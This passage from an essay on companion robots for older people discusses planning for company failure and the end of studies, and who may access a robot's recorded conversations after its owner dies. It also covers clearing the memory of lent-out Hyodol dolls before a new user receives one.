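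Some of these measures have drawbacks. Keeping functions on the robot makes it more expensive, and software that nobody updates can become a security risk. A warning at the start could spoil the pleasure of a companion that might last ten years. A failing company has little money or reason to keep its promises, so a public body that subsidises robots may need to require companies to set money aside or place their software with a third party.

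Ordinary endings need planning too. In the wellbeing studies, some people missed the robot when the research ended, even though they had known the end date from the beginning. The loss might be easier if people had fewer conversations with the robot each week and a person to talk to in between, as it can be when a course of therapy ends gradually. The case for planning endings rests on ethical argument and a handful of observed withdrawals, and no experiment described here compares a gradual ending with an abrupt one.

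### When the owner dies

When a robot's owner dies, it may still hold months of her conversations, including what she said about her son, who may inherit it. One of the four questions that Axelsson and colleagues draw from their workshops is who owns the robot and the data, and after a death the answer may differ for each. The son can inherit the machine as he inherits her television, but that doesn't mean he should be able to hear her complaints about him.

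Her family may want the recordings because they may be the last record of her voice, or may show whether she was in pain and whether anyone responded. But she may have spoken freely because she thought nobody in the family would ever listen. She also talked about her son and her neighbours, who had not consented. If she allowed welfare workers to receive information about her mood and sleep, she did so for her own care, and that purpose ended when she died.

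The simplest fair arrangement is to ask the owner while she can still decide. During setup, and again from time to time, she could choose to have everything deleted or name someone to receive all or part of it, such as stories about her childhood. If she never chooses, deletion is the safer default, because a company can't take back a secret it has shared. But some families will then lose recordings she would gladly have left them. These are ethical judgements, and they may differ between families and cultures.

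Designers also have to think about the robot's next user. Local governments in South Korea lend out Hyodol dolls, so when a user dies, her doll may go to someone else. Unless somebody clears its memory first, it could call the new user by the dead woman's name or ask about a son the new user doesn't have. Even before then, a relative who comes to empty the flat may set off the doll's homecoming greeting and hear it ask where she has been all day.
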